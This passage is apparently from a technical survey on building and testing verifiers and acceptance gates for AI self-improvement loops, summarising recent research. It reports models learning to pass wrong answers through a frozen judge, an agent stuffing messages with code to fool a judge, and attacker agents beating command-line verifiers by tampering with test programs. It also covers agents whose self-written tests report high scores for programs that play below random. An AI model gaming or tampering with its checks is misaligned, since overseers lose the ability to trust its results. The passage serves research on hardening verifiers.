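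Later methods that train without correct answers still do worse on average than training on verifiable rewards. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) compares two of them, Self-Harmony and Co-Reward, with verifiable rewards. Across eight benchmarks, verifiable rewards gave averages of 22.0% for one model and 34.1% for another, while both alternatives gave about 18.5% and 27% respectively. The stronger model's gap was especially large on 2024 AIME problems, where verifiable rewards gave 19.3% and the alternatives gave 8.4% and 9.4%, as one would expect if the majority answer is wrong more often on hard problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, both alternatives did slightly better than verifiable rewards.

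### Freezing the judge

The judge can also start as a copy of the model and stay fixed while the model learns, as in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which used Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge received only the problem and the final answer, so the model could not raise its score with a persuasive explanation.

One task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly every wrong answer with all four, so a test before training could easily have passed them all. Later, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge with three of the prompts, and its real performance suffered. Only the most explicit prompt kept working. With it, the model improved by roughly 20%, about as much as with an exact arithmetic checker.

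On simple integration problems, the model also kept improving even though the judge accepted about 10% of bad answers and rejected about 10% of good ones, but false acceptances slowly became more common. On Countdown, the same judge failed with three of the four prompts because the model could learn to trigger the judge's mistakes repeatedly. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

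Simonds and colleagues then had the model generate its own practice problems and trained it on them with the frozen judge. Its score on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a competition in solving integrals, rose by 8 percentage points to 43%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is less than two problems and the lead over GPT-4o is negligible.

The result with a different judge, GPT-4o, is more impressive. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o solved fewer of the exam problems than the model it was judging. Integration suits this method because checking an answer only requires differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding the integral. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the smaller judge. But Simonds and colleagues stopped training because of cost while the model was still improving,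 so it is unknown whether the gains would have lasted.

### Research agents and a lenient reviewer

A system that can choose which judge to believe can benefit from a judge's leniency without training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave research agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

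The agents could get feedback from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, and from three outside reviewing tools. The separate copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews and cited them in their final reports. The human experts rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

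Adding reviewers can make a verifier worse if a paper needs only one favourable verdict to pass. Suppose three reviewers each accept 10% of bad papers and a fourth accepts half of them. If their errors are independent, 64% of bad papers will pass, compared with 50% if the most lenient reviewer judged alone. Each new draft gives the agent another chance to pass.

The critical reviews did not help the agents much either. They contained many of the experts' main objections, such as the use of hand-picked data, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though the real problem was the design of the experiments. The separate copy of the model was also too generous, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts considered clear rejections.

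Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them. Their trust in the lenient reviewer therefore looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to cheat, but in an improvement loop it could let the same bad work through.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest available model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

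Because both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the stricter reviewers can tell good papers from bad or just reject nearly everything. To find out, researchers would have to give the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers, then count how many strong ones they reject and how many weak ones they accept.

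## Building and testing a verifier before use

A builder can test a verifier before any loop depends on it. The test needs cases for which the builder already knows the correct verdict. The results give the verifier's false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate, which is the share of good cases it rejects.

### Which cases to collect

Suppose an agent has to sort 200 invoices into monthly folders by due date and write a summary of the total owed each month. The verifier is a script that checks the finished folders and summary. Its builder has one correct result, called the reference solution.

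A verifier should at least accept the reference solution, but a script that accepts only exact copies of it would pass that test too. The builder therefore also needs correct results from people or models who solved the task in their own way. Near misses take less work to produce, because the builder can change one thing that matters in a correct result and already know the right verdict. The test set also needs empty results, because a check such as "every invoice in this folder belongs to this month" is true of an empty folder.

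The types of case below follow *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verifiers that AI agents write. The results below are made up.

| Kind of case | Invoice example | Right verdict | Cases | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | The builder's own result | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Cosmetic change | Summary rows in another order | Pass | 12 | 12 |
| Different valid solution | Month folders grouped by year | Pass | 12 | 7 |
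| Unfinished or empty | Month folders with nothing in them | Fail | 10 | 2 |
| Partial | No totals for two of the months | Fail | 10 | 0 |
| Near miss | One total wrong by 30 cents | Fail | 20 | 3 |
| Side effect | Correct folders, but one invoice altered | Fail | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | A report of success with no work behind it | Fail | 5 | 0 |

The verifier fails 5 of the 25 good cases, a false rejection rate of 20%, and passes 5 of the 50 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 10%. The individual errors are more useful than the rates. Suppose all five false rejections happened because the script looks for month folders only at the top level, which the task never required. The two empty results passed because the script doesn't count the invoices, and the three near misses passed because it rounds totals to whole dollars. All three faults are easy to fix.

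After the repairs the builder should run all the old cases again, and then new ones for a fair estimate.

The 10% figure also depends on this particular mix. If nearly all the bad candidates in the real loop are near misses, the expected figure is closer to 15%.

### How many cases bound a rare error

Suppose the repaired script rejects all 50 new bad cases. Its false acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all get the right verdict is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

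(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With zero errors in 50 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 6%, and with zero in 300 it is about 1%. With one error in n cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

In the earlier example, where 2% of proposed edits were improvements, the false acceptance rate had to be below 1.8% for half of the accepted edits to be good, and below 0.2% for nine-tenths of them to be good. Showing that a verifier meets the first target takes about 165 bad cases with none accepted, and showing that it meets the second takes about 1,500. It is wise to collect more, because a verifier with a true false acceptance rate of 0.5%, well within the 1.8% target, would still accept at least one of 165 bad cases more than half the time.

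The bound assumes that the cases are independent and resemble what the loop will produce. Fifty variants of one wrong answer tend to pass or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than fifty independent cases. A loop that searches for high scores can also find a fault that a random sample would almost never reveal, as in the example of the walking robot.

### Checking the test cases

Test cases can carry the wrong label, and a set can be too easy. Yin and colleagues put both their cases and the benchmarks' own verifiers through six checks:

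1. **Replay.** Run the trusted verifier on every case and compare its verdict with the label. Someone then settles each disagreement by reading the task.
2. **Repeat.** Run each case again from the same starting state. The verdict should not change.
3. **Record.** Keep track of which version of the verifier gave which verdict on which files.
4. **Look for contradictions.** Two cases that look identical to the verifier cannot have opposite labels.
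5. **Try trivial verifiers.** The set must expose a verifier that always passes, one that always fails, and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. **Break the verifier on purpose.** Remove or weaken one check, and some case should change its verdict. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

The last two are worth copying even for a small project. In the invoice example, the builder could delete the check for altered invoices and rerun the test cases. If no verdict changes, none of the cases was testing that check.

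These checks removed 45 of 267 tasks taken from public benchmarks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In 35 of those 37, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Gaia2's verifier

The verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, went through most of this process, and an agent fooled an early version of it. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 tasks in a simulated phone with email, chat, calendar and shopping apps. For each task, a person wrote down the shortest sequence of actions needed to complete it, counting only actions that change something, such as sending an email. The agent can read freely because reading changes nothing.

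The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool that changes something exactly as many times as it appears in the reference sequence. It then tries to match every reference action to one of the agent's. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly. For free text, a language-model judge compares the two versions using guidelines written for that tool. A match counts only if the agent had already done whatever the action depends on, and timed actions can be at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

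The judge has little to decide in most tasks, but more in search tasks, where the only action that counts is the message containing the answer. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as the reward in training, an agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer. The judge could not process the text and passed it. The designers added another judge check on the style of the message, using the same check for all tasks. It prevented further reward hacking in later experiments.

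Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the reference sequences. Some alterations keep a sequence correct and others break it, so the right verdict is known, and the whole set of tests can be rerun after every change to the verifier. They acknowledge that such tests catch only the errors somebody anticipated, and that an altered reference may look nothing like a real agent's work. The tests miss a message stuffed with code, for example.

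So they also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The baseline was the same language model, given all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

| | Agreement with people | Share of passed runs that were correct | Share of correct runs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These rates imply that about 140 of the runs were correct and 310 were incorrect. The language model alone passed roughly 100 of the incorrect runs, while Gaia2's verifier passed one or two. By the rule above, the verifier's false acceptance rate is below about 2% for runs like these, but this bound doesn't apply to an agent that trains against the verifier. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge instead, the share of correct runs that passed fell to 0.89, perhaps because the designers had tuned the prompts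 on Llama 3.3 70B.

The verifier rejects some reasonable solutions on purpose. For example, an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference used Chats. The designers avoid most such cases by writing tasks that state exactly what the user wants. The hand labels might not reveal the remaining cases, because people labelled each run with the verdict the verifier was supposed to give. This kind of verifier suits tasks that can be specified that precisely, but it would reject a lot of good work on looser ones.

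### Verifiers written by AI agents

A person had to write every reference sequence for Gaia2. Having an agent write the verifier would be far quicker, and VerifierBench measures how well that works. The agent gets the same instruction and environment as a solver and writes a program that returns pass or fail. Yin and colleagues then ran each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in total for 222 tasks. The tasks include calling software tools, changing databases and apps, and repairing code.

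All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting bad solutions than at passing good ones. The verifiers passed 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in the standard setup, passing 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, its verifiers passed 75.8% and rejected 90.4%. Results were much worse on tasks where the verifier had to inspect a changed environment. Averaged across models, verifiers for these tasks passed only 28% of valid solutions.

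A low rate of accepted attacks can be misleading, because the verifier may also reject valid solutions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions.

Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, depending on the settings, and they produced over 93% of the false rejections. Such a verifier wastes a loop's time but cannot damage the system, and testing it on a single correct solution is enough to reveal the problem.

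A rough calculation from the published rates that leaves out those verifiers indicates that the rest of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers passed well over 90% of valid solutions and about 7% to 11% of invalid ones. They look less strict than the averages suggest. If good edits were as rare as in the earlier example, such a verifier would still pass more bad edits than good ones.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the faults

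Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty verifiers and found that each one required something the task did not. One verifier for a bank's customer service had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another counted office items using a list of keywords that omitted headphones.

The agents had tested their verifiers, but inadequately. Half of the 16 verifiers had passed a correct solution, but that solution also met the unnecessary requirement. An agent that wrongly assumes a repair must go in a certain file will also put it there in its test solution, so more tests of that kind would not have helped. Testing with bad solutions would not have helped either, because a verifier can reject them for the wrong reason.

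For the other eight, the agent submitted the verifier before any correct solution had fully passed it. The agents admitted this in their final messages. Some had used up their 20 program runs, which had to cover both exploring the task and testing. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder made it run out more often and left its overall score almost unchanged. With the standard software, the number of tasks on which it ran out rose from 4 to 77 out of 127.

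Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in the verifier back to the instruction, the tool descriptions or the rules of the environment, then varying whatever the task leaves open and checking that the result still passes. They also recommend reserving some program runs for the final version. They did not test this advice. They picked the 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the even split between the two kinds of bad testing does not show how common each one is.

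### Instructions for the agent that writes the verifier

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to prevent such faults with better instructions. Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- **A list of evidence.** It tells the agent what the verifier will see, for example the conversation and the database before and after. Where the database can settle a question, it overrules whatever the candidate said it did.
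- **A library of rules.** It holds 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that a task takes for granted, such as asking for confirmation before a refund.
- **Nine principles for writing checks.** They tell the agent, among other things, to judge results and not methods, to make each check as loose as it can be while still separating right from wrong, and always to deliver a file that loads.

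On τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks described earlier, Veritas scored 0.79 and the best of seven ordinary agent programs scored 0.73, all using the same language model. The score is Cohen's kappa against the benchmark's own verdicts, with a missing verdict counted as an error. The difference is weak evidence by itself, because it comes to roughly five of the 166 candidates and each setup ran once. Zhang and colleagues had also used these tasks to design Veritas, and its airline and banking rules come from other parts of τ²-bench. Two benchmarks that they added after the design was final are a fairer test, and Veritas led on both, with 0.47 against 0.39 and 0.55 against 0.47.

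The choice of agent software made a much bigger difference. With the same model, the seven ordinary programs scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on τ²-bench. On Terminal-Bench, the program with the most accurate verdicts scored only 0.05 because it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 candidates.

Removing the nine principles from Veritas lowered its τ²-bench score from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same agent scored with no additions. The agent had more rules but no advice on how strictly to apply them, so it wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

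Even with the principles, Veritas passed only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks' own verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and pass wrong solutions, so a generated verifier loses points when it correctly rejects one of them. Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own agent program beat Veritas on three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the generated verifiers in an improvement loop.

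Another way to keep a verifier from copying one solution is to hide from its writer how that solution was produced. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 32,000 training tasks for agents that operate a computer. One agent sets up the starting state and the solved state. Another writes the check from the task description and those two states, without access to the scripts that built them. Wang and colleagues argue that if a single agent did both jobs, its check would tend to repeat the construction steps.

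The check must distinguish the starting state from the solved one. This is a weak requirement, because a script that only detects whether anything has changed could meet it. Language models then vote on whether each task is clear and hard to cheat, and trial runs by a capable agent show whether it is solvable and whether the score matches actual success. Training on the tasks raised one model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark with its own checks. Part of that gain may come from a first stage of training, which used 3,578 successful sessions that Wang and colleagues collected from a stronger model.

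### A generated verifier inside a loop

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) used generated verifiers to guide an improvement loop. For each task, the system writes a verifier and a set of test states for it, then freezes the verifier before searching for better instructions for the agent that does the task. On 30 file-organising tasks, the search raised the number actually solved from 6 to 18 for the model GLM-5.2 and from 27 to 30 for a Claude model.

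The verifiers correctly judged all 141 test states, which would put their error rate below about 2% by the 3/n rule. They were later wrong on 9 of 122 states (7.4%) that agents produced while doing the tasks. Claude had written both the verifiers and the test states, so the tests probably missed the same cases as the verifiers. The 122 states are also not a fair sample, because the system saved only the state that the verifier scored highest in each round, but those are the candidates that matter most to a loop.

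Three of the nine errors were false acceptances. In one task, the agent had to put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the verifier checked only five. GLM-5.2 skipped the other three and passed. The system compared this result with a correct one from Claude, turned the differences into new test cases and added the missing folders to the verifier. It fixed the faults behind all three false acceptances this way. The repairs themselves used under 1% of the computing in that stage. GLM-5.2 then solved one of the three tasks.

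VeriEvolve still depends on a human-written verifier, the one supplied with the benchmark. No model in the system has access to its code or verdicts, but Li and colleagues used it to decide which generated verifiers were good enough to enter the loop, to find which accepted results were wrong, and to confirm that Claude's results were right. On database tasks, they used it to exclude 3 of the 18 generated verifiers.

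As a possible replacement, Li and colleagues looked at flagging any accepted result from the weaker model that differs from the stronger model's. This would have flagged all three false acceptances, but also 10 of the 18 correct results. A person would have had to review 13 results to find 3 errors, which is practical for 30 tasks but not for 30,000.

### Alternating attack and repair

Prepared test cases include only the attacks their author thought of, but an AI agent can look for others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models could not see the verifiers, but they succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one left the others.

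In the original setup, the verifier ran in the environment where the agent had just been working, so the agent could tamper with the programs that the tests relied on. Zeng and colleagues' remedy starts with running the verifier in a fresh environment and copying in only the files that the task asks for. They get a first list of those files by running the reference solution and seeing what it changes.

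Then a loop of attack and repair begins:

1. **Attack.** One agent tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code but not change it.
2. **Repair.** If the attack works, another agent edits the verifier or shortens the list of copied files.
3. **Validation.** A reviewer checks that the repair has not changed what the task requires. Every stored correct solution must still pass. Finally, a fresh agent solves the task with no hints, and its solution has to pass too.

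A repair that fails validation goes back with the reasons. An accepted one becomes the next target, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had no part in the loop, then attacked the results. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

| | Honest attempts | Attacks with no help | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
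| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspaces | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the workspaces accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks by attackers who could not read the verifier, and it did not make honest attempts fail more often. It barely hindered an attacker who could read the verifier. The loop helped in both cases, but an attacker with the code still succeeded 63% of the time, so the agent should not have access to the code. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were much the same. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the third strong model, separation lowered the success rate of unaided attacks only from 23% to 20%, and the loop then lowered it to 8%.

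Fifteen rounds of attack and repair lowered Opus 5's success rate with the code from 96% to 63%, and the first two rounds alone brought it down to 77%. When the attacker in the loop didn't have the code, Opus 5 with the code still succeeded 91% of the time afterward. Collecting up to 15 successful attacks and repairing everything at once, with validation, left the rate at 83%.

All these rates come from three attempts per task. Opus 5 had beaten 295 tasks across three benchmarks before hardening, and afterwards it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence about any single task, because an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. A model in training may make thousands of attempts, and it gets a reward whenever one works.

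### Valid solutions lost to stricter checks

A verifier can stop more attacks simply by rejecting more of everything. When Zeng and colleagues removed the validation step, Opus 5's attack success rate with the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%. Anyone measuring only attacks would have chosen that version.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier form of the loop to KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. To save compute, they tested each repair only against the reference solution. The repaired verifier blocked every attack by two stronger models, but it also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had blocked a standard way of loading custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate but the reference solution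 never uses.

One round of the loop detected the problem and narrowed the block, but later rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks because all the tasks shared their repairs. Zhong and colleagues then showed the repairing agent some of the honest solutions that had failed and asked it to relax the checks. After that, honest attempts passed more than 90% of the time, as they had before hardening, and the attacks still failed.

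On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a fresh agent did test every repair, and the loss was smaller. Successful attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, while the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a new check compared intermediate values with the reference. It stopped agents that faked success, but it also rejected agents that had fixed the model by a different method.

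The later version by Zeng and colleagues loses less, probably because it also replays a collection of correct solutions. But replaying old solutions is not sufficient either. After one repair, all 11 stored solutions to a task passed, but a new, valid solution failed because the repair had removed a file that only the new solution needed. This failure revealed the problem, and the next repair restored the file.

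Some tasks can't be verified by checking the final state. In one, the agent had to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the contents. Inside the test environment, a file that was overwritten and then deleted looks the same as one that was only deleted. The builder has to record more of what happens during the task or drop it.

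## Deciding whether to accept a change

The simplest acceptance gate is greedy and keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current version, or incumbent. A more careful gate compares the two on the same cases and allows for chance differences in their scores. If it rejects the candidate, it restores everything the candidate changed, including prompts, memory and tests.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

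In the invoice example, a program that read 163 of 200 dates correctly replaced one that read 150. That gain is more convincing if the two programs disagree on fewer invoices. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 25 invoices, and the new program is right on 19 of those. If the programs were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the new program would be right on 19 or more 0.7% of the time. If they disagree on 61 invoices and the new program is right on 37, the gain is still 13, but luck would produce a gain at least that large about 6% of the time.

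For two programs of similar quality, the typical error in the measured gain is

√(q / n)

where q is the share of cases on which they disagree and n is the number of cases. With 10% disagreement on 200 cases, this is 2.2 points. Testing each program on its own 200 invoices would give an error of about 4.3 points.

Detecting a small gain still takes many cases. If the gate should have at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, and an 80% chance of catching a real gain, it needs about 250 cases for a gain of five points and about 1,500 for a gain of two.

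### The luckiest of fifty variants

Luck inflates the best of many noisy scores. Suppose 50 variants of an agent would each solve half of all possible tasks, and a loop tests them on 200. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, so the best variant will score about 58%. A greedy gate with an incumbent at 50% would record an eight-point gain even though nothing has improved. The inflation is smaller when the variants make many of the same mistakes.

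*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a reused set of cases. Compared with a test of the final instructions on 600 other cases, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 cases for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

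The prompt optimiser GEPA had the same problem. When it started from its own best program and used 16 validation cases, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks tested. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

An accepted version whose score was inflated by luck can also block later progress. If its score was eight points too high, a candidate that is really five points better may still lose to it on the same cases. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in but do not separate it from other causes. Drawing new cases every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs.

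### Turning the comparison into a bet

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate that bets on the candidate. The gate starts with a balance of 1 and bets only on cases where exactly one of the two versions is right. Each time, it bets half its balance that the candidate is right, so a win multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the balance reaches 20.

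If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, so the average stake never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the gate checks its stake, so the gate can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, or ten wins with one loss. In the invoice example, 19 wins and 6 losses leave a stake of about 35, while 37 wins and 24 losses leave 0.2.

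ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen models while another model repeatedly edited their prompts. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. A greedy gate that reused the same 40 questions accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain on 120 separate questions. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

Many of the greedy gate's mistakes were harmless. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing, even though none of its accepted edits helped. When ZayxShawn planted a moderate improvement for the loop to find, PACE gained 14 points, less than the greedy gate's 18.

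### An error budget for the whole run

If a loop proposes 100 useless candidates, a gate with a 5% risk of false acceptance per candidate could accept five of them on average. Lu proves that the chance of any false acceptance in a run is at most the sum of the risks allowed for each decision, including decisions to reject. To keep the total risk at 5% over 100 candidates, each decision may carry only a 0.05% risk. The stake in ZayxShawn's gate would then have to reach 2,000, which takes 19 wins in a row.

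*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) handles runs of unlimited length by giving each new edit a smaller share of one fixed budget, and it keeps the current version when the evidence for an edit is inconclusive.

A strict gate can stop a self-improvement loop by rejecting every change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared five gates across six combinations of benchmark and model. Two of the gates limited the risk of even one false acceptance in a run. One of these accepted no changes in 30 runs, and the other accepted three in total.

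The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that are seriously worse. It also uses a betting test, and each accepted change lowers the stake required to accept the next. With the paper's settings and an even split of the budget, the stake must reach 100/(R + 1), where R is the number of changes accepted so far. A language model can shift more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about them.

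With TRUST, 2.8% of accepted changes failed to improve the system, compared with 45.6% for a greedy gate. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will make the system worse by ten points or more.

The final results were also closer than those percentages suggest. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, the greedy gate 23.6 and PACE 22.4. With five runs per combination, TRUST's 1.2-point lead over the greedy gate could easily be chance.

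Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running 336 loops, and none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Choosing a candidate on half of the cases and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average. A strict paired test lost 7 and 12 points for two models on TREC, a question-classification task.

Testing on more cases helped on some tasks but not all. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 cases raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on school mathematics problems.

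In these loops, the first rewrite often helped a great deal and most later ones did harm. A strict gate with only a few test cases risks rejecting the one change that matters, while a loop with a greedy gate can often recover from a bad acceptance in a later round. A strict gate makes more sense once the easy gains are gone, or where a bad change is hard to undo.

### How questions use up a held-out set

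Picking the best of many variants fixed in advance inflates the winning score, but the inflation grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 50 equally good variants to 200 raises the highest score from about 58% to 60%. The inflation grows much faster when earlier scores are used to choose which variants to try next.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows this. Suppose someone submits 200 sets of random answers to a held-out set of 200 yes-or-no questions, keeps the roughly 100 sets that scored above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will score about 71% on those questions and 50% on new ones, because each score revealed a little about which answers were right. A language model that sees the scores of earlier prompts and combines features of the best ones may do something similar without intending to cheat.

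In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show the same effect with ordinary analysis. They generated random data in which no variable predicted the label. An analyst chose variables that correlated with the label in both the training set and the held-out set, then built a classifier from them. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

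They propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. It scores the candidate on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two scores are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

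This lets a designer check a very large number of candidates, as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment with random data, it removed the false 63%. But the proof requires far more data than most loops have. Under its constants, a designer would need about 17 million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, allowing for ten overfitted candidates. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so a builder who copies the method should test it on random data first.

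The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. For k submissions and n cases, the error in the reported best score grows at most in proportion to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. A leaderboard that updates only when a submission beats the previous best by a preset margin can accept a great many submissions and still estimate the best score accurately, but it doesn't give accurate scores for the others. Another version calculates the margin from the data, requiring a gain of more than one standard error in a paired comparison.

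A participant who uses several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel branches of a loop that each get their own feedback would probably count as separate accounts.

Overfitting is often milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that competitors who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder.

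Short answers reduce the risk of fitting the held-out set by luck because they can form fewer different sequences. Over 20 rounds, exact scores on 200 tasks can form 201²⁰ sequences, while accept-or-reject answers with at most three acceptances can form only 1,351. Each sequence could lead the loop to a different final version, and each additional version is another chance for a lucky fit. Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument for a second method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no.

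For 200 tasks, a standard worst-case bound puts the measured score of a version fixed in advance within 10 points of its true score, with 95% confidence. For the final version, the bound widens to 17 points after those 20 accept-or-reject answers and to 52 points, too wide to be useful, after 20 exact scores.

### Agents that write their own tests

These methods assume that someone other than the candidate's author controls the test cases. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write both their own policy and their own tests.

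Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games. A run started with a weak program and a few tests, and in each of ten rounds the agent could rewrite both. The researchers separately measured how well each program played in hidden episodes with slightly different rules, such as having the game sometimes repeat the previous action. The agents never saw these results.

When only the agent's own judgement decided whether to accept a change, its final self-score was at least 0.70 out of 1 for all 35 pairs of model and game, but 15 of the 35 final programs scored below random play.

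Six of those 15 were in Pong, where the programs got −21, the worst possible score. Random play gets −20.7, so they had learned nothing but were hardly worse than random. The other nine are more striking. Qwen3.6-Plus scored zero in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, though its self-scores were between 0.92 and 0.96. Random play gets 148 points in Space Invaders.

A self-score here is usually the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the program plays 90% as well as it should. A program can pass a test that checks whether its paddle moves towards the ball and still miss the ball in a real game. Such tests can be useful for debugging, but relying on them alone to accept a change is risky.

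Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed nearly all its own tests throughout, even though its hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2.

### A hidden audit that answers accept or reject

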